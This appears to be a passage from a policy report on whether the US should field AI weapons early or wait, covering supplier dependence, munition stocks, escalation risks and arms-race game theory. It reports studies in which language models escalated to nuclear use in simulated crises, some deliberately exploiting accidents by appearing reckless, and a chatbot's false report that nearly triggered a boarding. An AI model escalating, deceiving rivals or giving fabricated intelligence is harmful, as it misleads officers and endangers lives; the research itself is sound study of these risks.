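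### Dependence on a few suppliers

Only a few companies make the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Pentagon has given several of them contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Anthropic dispute showed how quickly such a relationship can end. Analysts who had learned how Claude behaved had to prepare to switch models within six months, in a year when the United States was fighting Iran.

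Ordinary weapons also create this kind of dependence. GAO found that the Pentagon had neither decided how much F-35 maintenance to do itself nor obtained the technical data it would need. Deployed squadrons sometimes could not make their own repairs because they had no access to that data. From 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, more than $114 million in bonuses meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts. Both generally stagnated or got worse, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

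To maintain an AI weapon itself, an army needs the right to keep a working copy of the model, test it independently and retrain it, much as it needs a repair manual for other equipment. Without these rights in the contract, it must ask the supplier for help whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. A second supplier makes the army somewhat less dependent on the first, but the army then has to test two models and train its soldiers to use both.

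### Replicator and the new command

The Pentagon has already tried to field cheap autonomous weapons quickly. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to supply "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, for about $1 billion over two years. When the deadline arrived, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the armed forces had received hundreds. The exact figure is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

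People familiar with the programme told reporters that some of the systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different companies at once. That problem is especially serious for readiness, because drones save no labour if each one needs its own pilot.

Replicator's defenders say it changed how the Pentagon buys new technology, and officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Both may be true, but drones on contract add nothing to what a unit can do now. Public accounts give the number of drones delivered, but not the number of crews the armed forces had trained to use them.

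Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is partly an answer to this. Vincent reported that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 (*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have powers like those of a separate armed service and bring buyers, engineers and operators together. Hegseth also announced new military specialities in autonomy, so that people who learn to use these weapons can make a career of it. Without them, an expert drone operator's next posting may be an unrelated job, such as driving a truck.

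The timetable is short. The planners had until 4 December to instruct the services on the new career fields, and they aim to choose a commander by 7 January. Vincent reports that the command should reach "initial operational capability", an early stage at which it can do some of its work, by 1 October 2027. The command also needs legislation, but the planners say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

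In its first year the command will probably draw on experienced people from existing units, because new recruits take time to train. Managers will also have to adapt to another reorganisation. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that only three months before the announcement, Hegseth had put unmanned systems under a new manager who answers directly to top leadership. GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to deliver weapons faster. The new command is unlikely to improve readiness by the end of 2027, but it could by the early 2030s if it keeps skilled people in their jobs.

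### What waiting costs

The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly a large war can use up proven weapons. The best public figures are CSIS estimates, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies cited in October, according to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). In the 39-day campaign, American forces fired:

- 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot interceptors, out of about 2,330
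- 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at greater heights, out of about 360
- at least 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a third of the stock

The Patriot figures amount to 27 to 37 interceptors a day. After further fighting in July, the stock had fallen by some 65% by the end of that month, according to a think tank's estimate reported in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). If the estimate starts from the same pre-war total, about 815 interceptors were left, enough for 22 to 30 days at the campaign's average rate.

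IISS expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to replace. CSIS judged in November that the United States had enough missiles to fight Iran again, but expressed "great concern" about a war with China, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

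These numbers support the case for cheap AI weapons, but less than they may seem to. A small interceptor drone that steers itself could shoot down a slow attack drone and save a Patriot missile that costs about $4 million. It could not stop a ballistic missile, the job that makes Patriot and THAAD hard to replace. AI software like Maven also finds more targets, and each extra one takes a bomb or missile to strike. An army that fields such software without buying more munitions may run out sooner.

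Waiting also leaves troops exposed to cheap drones. In January 2024 a single attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Guns, jammers, nets and better shelters can stop many of these drones without AI, but jammers do little against a drone that steers itself. An army that has never flown self-steering drones in exercises is less likely to know where its own defences are weak.

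Tactics become outdated in the same way. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "slow and incomplete application" of lessons from recent wars to American training and doctrine. A tank crew that has trained only against other tanks may still park in the open, where a drone can find it in minutes. The crew can learn to hide and move without having AI weapons of its own if someone flies drones against it in training.

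A military that waits to use AI weapons in combat can still use AI in training and maintenance. Units can practise against it, and mechanics can use it to predict which aircraft parts will fail. A wrong prediction may ground a good aircraft for a day, and ordinary inspections should catch most of the bad parts the AI misses.

### One year and five years

| | Field early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | Fewer units are available while crews retrain. There are more drones, but little evidence of how well they work. | More units are available. Missile stocks are still low, and crews have little practice with AI. |
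| After five years, if the AI weapons work | Crews are experienced, and cheap weapons do some of the work of costly missiles. | Missile stocks can recover, but crews may have to learn to use AI weapons during a crisis. |
| After five years, if they work badly | The army has lost money and training time, and its older skills have faded. | Proven forces are intact, and the army can learn from others' mistakes. |

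Over one year, waiting looks better for most units, because retraining takes up their time immediately and, judging by Replicator, the weapons may arrive late. A country that expects an attack within months might still choose not to wait if it has a simple drone that its soldiers can learn to use in a week.

Over five years, an army that fields AI weapons early will be readier than one that waits, provided the weapons work and it pays for crews and upkeep as well as drones. But an army that waits gives up much less readiness than it appears to in the table if it uses the time to rebuild its missile stocks and train against AI.

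The next three years will be difficult for the United States under either option. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a "window of vulnerability" that will last until missile stocks recover. The Autonomous Warfare Command will spend much of that period recruiting and organising, so American forces will be short of their best proven munitions while most of their AI units are still learning.

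## Which option makes escalation more likely?

An army that fields AI weapons early may start a fight by accident, but waiting may tempt a rival to attack. No public evidence links the outbreak of a war to an AI weapon. Some possible causes of escalation have occurred in real crises with older weapons, some have appeared only in wargames and experiments, and some are supported only by argument.

### A mistake that looks like an attack

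Suppose a drone boat patrolling near a disputed island mistakes a coastguard cutter for a warship and sinks it. The cutter's government does not know why the drone attacked. If it concludes that the attack was deliberate, it may sink a ship in return. The leaders of the country that owns the drone did not order the first attack, so the retaliation looks to them like an unprovoked attack on their sailors.

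The risk of accidental escalation depends on how often the weapons meet a rival's forces. In an invented example, a navy's drone boats make 100,000 patrols a year near a rival's ships, and on average one of them ends in a mistaken attack. If the rival retaliates after one in ten of these attacks, there is about a 40% chance of at least one exchange of fire within five years.

People have made such mistakes in dangerous crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences (Lin-Greenberg, 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). President Kennedy held back, and the crisis ended the next day. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate. Two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its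 war with Iraq, and some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision. Patriot's errors in 2003 caused no wider conflict because the victims were allies.

In the closest known case involving AI, a chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts, and American forces then nearly boarded the ship. China would probably have seen a boarding as deliberate, because people would have ordered it.

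Software makes a mistake harder to explain. Engineers may need weeks to find out why a model chose the wrong target, and the victim may not believe them, since a state that attacked on purpose could also blame its software. But a victim that wants to avoid war can accept the explanation without looking weak. Mistaken attacks by people and older automated weapons are well documented, and most did not lead to larger wars. No public case exists of an AI weapon mistakenly attacking a rival state's forces and setting off retaliation.

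### Faster than people can intervene

A mistake may be harder to contain if the other side's weapons are automated too. Michael Horowitz examined this danger in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". In a talk on the same work, summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he used military history to consider arms races, crises and escalation during a war. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. A leader who could lose within hours has little time to negotiate and a strong reason to let the weapons fire first.

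CNAS (2021) warned that if combat moves faster than people can manage, they might lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. It reported that Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity" and that some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses another common name for this kind of escalation, "flash wars". The term recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% before most of them recovered within the hour. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago exchange helped to stop the fall, but no authority can pause two armies at once.

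Whether an automated exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds, as well as on speed. Suppose both sides' drones answer each attack with an average of 1.5 attacks two seconds later. Thirty seconds after one mistaken shot, the latest round of replies would be about 440 attacks. If they answered each attack with an average of only 0.8, the exchange would die out after about five attacks in total. Each side can set its own rate, but the outcome depends on both, and an enemy is unlikely to disclose its rules for returning fire.

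No such war has happened. Many of the fastest automated weapons in service are defensive, such as ships' guns that shoot down missiles, and they stop firing when the missiles stop coming. Russian and Ukrainian self-steering drones mostly attack targets that a person has picked, and the war was already large when they came into use.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied the danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves:

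1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
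4. China began unrestricted submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

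RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but two other causes are easier to see in the foundation's account. The Americans did not understand a move that an AI had suggested, and China seems to have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. A single game cannot show how often either would happen, and the players were imagining weapons that neither country had deployed on a large scale.

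RAND also judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States mostly followed the first arrangement and China the second. But the allies' caution left China to decide when to escalate, and it was the allied fleets that withdrew.

### Networks that reward striking first

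The opening American cyberattack had little effect because the Chinese carrier was not modern enough to depend on its AI adviser. A more advanced ship would have lost more. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the "capability/vulnerability paradox". An army that connects its sensors, commanders and weapons becomes more effective but also comes to depend on the connections, which gives an enemy a reason to destroy them in the first hour of a war. Knowing this, the army has a reason to strike while its network still works.

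An example with invented numbers shows how this can push two cautious states into war. Suppose each side values winning at 100, losing at -100, and peace at 0, and any war lowers the result for each side by another 50. If both sides have an even chance of winning no matter who attacks first, war is worth -50 to each of them on average, so neither gains by starting one.

Now suppose both sides depend on networks, and whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning. Striking first brings an average loss of 10 (70 − 30 − 50), and being struck first brings an average loss of 90 (30 − 70 − 50). Both sides still prefer peace. But if either side thinks the other is more than 11% likely to be about to attack, striking first has the smaller expected loss, because 11% of 90 is about 10. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes an attack seem more likely.

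Attackers do target networks first. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. But Russia had already decided to invade, so the attack does not show that a vulnerable network can cause a war, and that part of Schneider's theory remains unproven.

Waiting does not remove the danger either, because proven forces also rely on satellites and data links. AI increases that reliance most when it connects a whole theatre of war, as in the targeting network that Kuntz wants for Taiwan. A small drone that carries its own model and needs no radio link increases it little.

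### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Some evidence suggests that drones make crises safer. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million. The United States replied with a cyberattack, and Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.

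Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven wargames to test whether the missing crew explains such restraint. He randomly assigned 28 players with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all killed. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

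None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams that recommended strikes would be the same three that had lost a crew would have been one in 35.

The players' discussions suggest why. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia the bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", though they still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily and took greater risks, such as sending troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. In Lin-Greenberg's separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than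 to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

This is good evidence about how American officers react to losing one cheap, remotely piloted aircraft. But the teams played against a script, not an opponent who could retaliate, and in a real crisis politicians would make the final decision. Deaths do not always lead to strikes. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised forces but did not attack.

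The games also omit cases in which a drone kills people. In 2024, a drone attack that put no pilot at risk killed American soldiers at Tower 22, and five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Lin-Greenberg's results therefore provide little evidence of how a state would react if an AI weapon killed its sailors by mistake.

States may also get into more incidents when they have less to lose. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones can make it politically easier to use force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation might be more willing to shoot drones down. If a lost drone is a fifth as likely as a lost crew to bring retaliation, but states lose five times as many drones as crews, the total risk is unchanged.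 In the RAND game, an extreme example, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could affect escalation without controlling any weapon, by shaping the options an officer sees. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first well-known test. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

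Every model escalated at the start, sometimes very suddenly, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in some simulations (about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions), while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are now obsolete, but the gap between the two GPT-4 versions suggests that safety training matters a great deal.

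In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

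GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when games had a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it was cautious and lost all four it played against other models. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. So a model that seems safe in one test may be dangerous in another. A real crisis can also have a deadline, such as the hour when an invasion fleet will reach the beach.

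Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had made the move knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had worsened an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Some models that had escalated by accident tried to exploit it by letting the rival think they were reckless, which a human government might also be tempted to do.

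*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger but simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising. Eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 multiple-choice answers in total.

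In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. They chose a threat or an attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect the countries' real policies. The models' inconsistency is harder to justify. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others.

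GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use them. Payne's games averaged 16 turns, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent and Jensen and colleagues' models were answering a single question.

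None of these tests closely resembles military use. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues say their format does not approximate real use, partly because it leaves out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers. A military tool would also have its own instructions and documents, and officers would review its advice. The results therefore cannot be used to predict how often AI advice would lead to war.

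The tests are better evidence that such advice is unreliable. A planner who asks a model once may not realise that a second try would have produced a different answer, and officers who have learned to trust the software may not ask again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes the difficulty more broadly.

 According to this 2026 paper, nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation.

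### What waiting could tempt a rival to do

Suppose a rival's AI weapons work and the defender's will not be ready for three years. The rival has a 60% chance of a successful invasion now and expects that to fall to 40% once the defender's are ready. If it would gain as much from winning as it would lose from defeat, attacking is worthwhile only while its chance is above 50%, so a government that was content to wait may decide to attack soon.

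Japan faced a choice like this in 1941. Its navy was about 70% as strong as America's, but the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme, and Japanese planners expected that ratio to fall to about 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo gave Japan even less time to act. Japan had a temporary advantage and feared falling further behind, and it attacked in December 1941 although many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. German generals had a similar fear in 1914, when they expected Russia's army to be too strong to beat by about 1917, but historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War.

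Other states have let such chances pass. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting them, although some American officials favoured doing so. A rival would also find it harder to rely on an advantage in AI than on one in battleships, because its own AI weapons might be untested too.

Either option can make escalation more likely by creating a large military gap that one side expects to change. The American shipbuilding programme that alarmed Japan was an attempt to catch up after years of building little. Similarly, an army that waits and then announces a vast AI force for 2029 may give its rival a reason to attack in 2028. Early fielding can have the same effect if it succeeds, because the rival then becomes the side that is falling behind.

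Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is hard to count, so two states may both think they would win. They also argue that fear of a surprise attack can make a state quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded. They are writing about future AI that outperforms people, not about drones, and they offer arguments rather than new data.

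In every one of Payne's simulated games about a rising power and a declining one, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted. This is only weak support for the idea of a closing window, because the models' instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and the result mainly shows that they followed the story they were given.

A state that falls behind may also threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. NATO relied heavily on nuclear weapons in the 1950s because it thought the Soviet army was too large to stop by other means. Pakistan today threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, as Jensen and colleagues note. If AI gave the United States a large advantage in conventional war, Russia or China might do the same. If the United States fell behind, it might have to rely more on nuclear threats to protect Taiwan. States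 have adopted such policies before, but there is no evidence yet that AI has led any state to do so.

RAND concluded in a study for the US Air Force that American deterrence would probably become weaker and less stable if the country fell behind in the broader shift to new technologies and ways of fighting. But it found that small improvements in capability are rarely, if ever, decisive when deterrence fails. Waiting two years for one type of drone is therefore unlikely to provoke a war by itself, though falling behind in targeting, drones and electronic warfare at the same time could be much more dangerous.

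### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear-armed states already automate parts of their warning systems, using satellites and radars to detect launches and computers to process the signals, but they have mostly kept people in charge of the decision to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partial exception called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone had switched it on, Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as radiation and tremors. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use.

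Time matters because a missile can cross between continents in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in about 15 minutes or less. After officers have detected the launch and briefed the leader, only a few minutes may remain to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm.

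AI could help by detecting launches sooner or checking one sensor against another, which would give leaders more time. It could also produce more false alarms, as Horowitz warned, because algorithms can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Even with a good system, most alarms will be false because nuclear attacks are so rare. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the system gives one false alarm a decade, only about one alarm in 100 will be real. James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that AI tools for strategic decisions will be destabilising because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking, of which Petrov's judgement is a good example.

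Fear of a first strike can also encourage automation. Experts convened by RAND warned that AI might lead states to believe their nuclear forces were becoming easier to find and destroy (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Horowitz argues that leaders are more likely to automate their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive a first strike.

Governments may also hope that automation will make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of Parliament and two samples of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to interfere. All three groups provided some evidence that a threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically was more credible or effective than one that left people in control, but the results were inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such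 systems, which could increase the risk of nuclear war.

### Comparing the dangers

| Path to escalation | Option that opens it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken attack looks deliberate | Early fielding | Observed with people and older weapons, but not with AI weapons |
| Automated forces react too fast for people to stop | Early fielding by both sides | Simulated in RAND's wargame, otherwise argued |
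| Dependence on a network rewards striking first | Mostly early fielding | Argued, though attackers have struck networks first |
| A language model gives rash or inconsistent advice | Early fielding | Simulated |
| A rival uses a temporary advantage | Waiting | Observed with older weapons, argued for AI |
| A weaker side strikes before it falls further behind | Either | Observed with older weapons, argued for AI |
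| A weaker side threatens nuclear use earlier | Either | Observed with conventional forces, argued for AI |

For the next few years, fielding the weapons early seems more likely than waiting to cause a clash, at least when autonomous weapons patrol close to a rival's forces. A fault and a nearby target are enough to cause a mistaken attack. Waiting would cause a war only if a rival believed that its advantage was real and temporary, and wanted something enough to fight for it.

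A war caused by waiting to field AI weapons would probably be worse than one started by a mistaken attack. Governments have usually managed to stop after a mistaken attack, but a rival that attacks on purpose has planned to keep fighting. The danger of a deliberate attack grows the longer an army waits and the more kinds of AI weapon it goes without.

The risk of an accident also depends greatly on how an AI weapon is deployed. An autonomous anti-ship drone that circles over a rival's warships every day could start a war by mistake, but is very unlikely to if it stays in a warehouse until an invasion begins.

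## Does competition force every side to field early, and could an agreement change that?

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that a country that waits will fall behind one that does not. If the United States and its rivals all reason this way, they may all field weapons they do not trust, and none will gain an advantage.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to field an AI weapon now or wait for better evidence that it works. A country that fields it alone gains an advantage of a, and its rival loses the same amount. Each country that fields the weapon also has a probability p of causing an accident, such as a mistaken attack that leads to a border clash, and each country loses D for every accident.

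If both countries wait, each gets 0. If only one fields the weapon, that country gets a − pD and the other gets −a − pD. If both field it, their advantages cancel out but either force may cause an accident, so each country gets −2pD.

When the rival waits, a country does better by fielding the weapon if a − pD is more than 0. When the rival fields it, the country does better by fielding it too if −2pD is more than −a − pD. Both conditions come to the same thing:

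a > pD.

If a is larger than pD, fielding is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a is smaller than pD, waiting is. With a = 2 and D = 10, a country's results are:

| Its choice | p = 0.1, rival waits | p = 0.1, rival fields | p = 0.3, rival waits | p = 0.3, rival fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 1 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
| Wait | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5 |

When p is 0.1, both countries field the weapon and lose 2 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It arises because each country loses D in an accident, but the country that risks causing it counts only its own loss. When p is 0.3, both countries wait even without a treaty.

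A safer weapon can leave both countries worse off. If engineers cut p from 0.3 to 0.15, both countries field the weapon and lose 3 each, whereas at 0.3 they lose nothing. A test programme that makes a weapon only moderately reliable may have this effect.

Nobody knows p for a new AI weapon, so each country acts on its own estimate. Suppose the true value is 0.3, but one country has tested badly and believes it is 0.1. That country fields the weapon and gets −1, while its careful rival waits and gets −5. Each country therefore has reason to care how well the other tests.

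The game leaves out the possibility that a weapon makes both sides safer. If drones help defenders more than attackers, as they might in the Taiwan Strait, two countries that both have them may be less likely to fight. If the lower risk of war were worth 3 to each country, each would gain 1 if both fielded the drones at p = 0.1.

A country may also fear falling behind more than it wants to lead. Suppose it still gains 2 by fielding the weapon alone, but loses 5 by being the only country without it. With D = 10 and p = 0.3, it does better to wait if its rival waits (0 instead of −1) and to field the weapon if its rival does (−6 instead of −8). It will therefore field the weapon if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

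In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma* and argue that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found that such a race could take this form or three others, in which both countries pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the country behind it sees a chance to overtake and races on. Which form it takes depends mostly on how much harm the countries think a loss of control would do them.

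A superintelligence that escaped control might destroy both countries, so D would be enormous. Most accidents with AI weapons would do far less damage, which makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely for ordinary drones. In a trust dilemma, two countries can hold back if each is convinced the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would field the weapon even if it were certain the other was waiting, so an agreement also has to penalize cheating.

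### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

In the two-country game, each side can only field or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each side choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that harms everyone.

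A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
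|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when skill matters more and when the teams are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is only as capable as its rival can win by being slightly less careful, and the rival can do the same. If each team knows only its own capability, the teams that take risks are mainly the weak ones, which seldom win. But when teams are not very hostile and skill matters little, they can be safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own.

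Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed an important assumption by modeling a race between two states that the side with the higher score usually wins but can lose through bad luck. A number they call *decisiveness*, m, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

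Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive (when m is higher), because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close give up more safety. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, states were safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, as long as m was below about 6.

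Four historical cases illustrate the model. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. The United States built missiles quickly during the false missile gap, while most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One case of each kind, chosen by the researchers, is not enough to test the model. The missile case also shows a country building more weapons rather than skipping safety checks.

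An experiment offers more direct evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move a step and a half and get a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

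The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The opponent's behavior mattered more. After an opponent chose unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were 80% to 90% higher. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

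The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and in their game an accident harmed only the player who took the risk. Still, the copying is a warning for armed forces, because a country might also rush when it hears that a rival is rushing, even if its own tests give it good reason to wait.

### Is military AI an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, objects to calling this competition an arms race. He points out that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon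 spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

Hegseth's October 2026 request of $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems is ten times that older figure, though it covers whole drones as well as software. Even if Congress approves the request, meeting Wallace's test would also require evidence that China is spending abnormally fast in response to America, and China does not publish its spending on military AI.

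Scharre still sees risk in the competition. He calls it a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. His main worry about fielding, which is close to the two-country game, is that armed forces that want to be first may skip tests and field accident-prone weapons. He advises officials to stop talking about an arms race, because the phrase gives rivals a reason to hurry.

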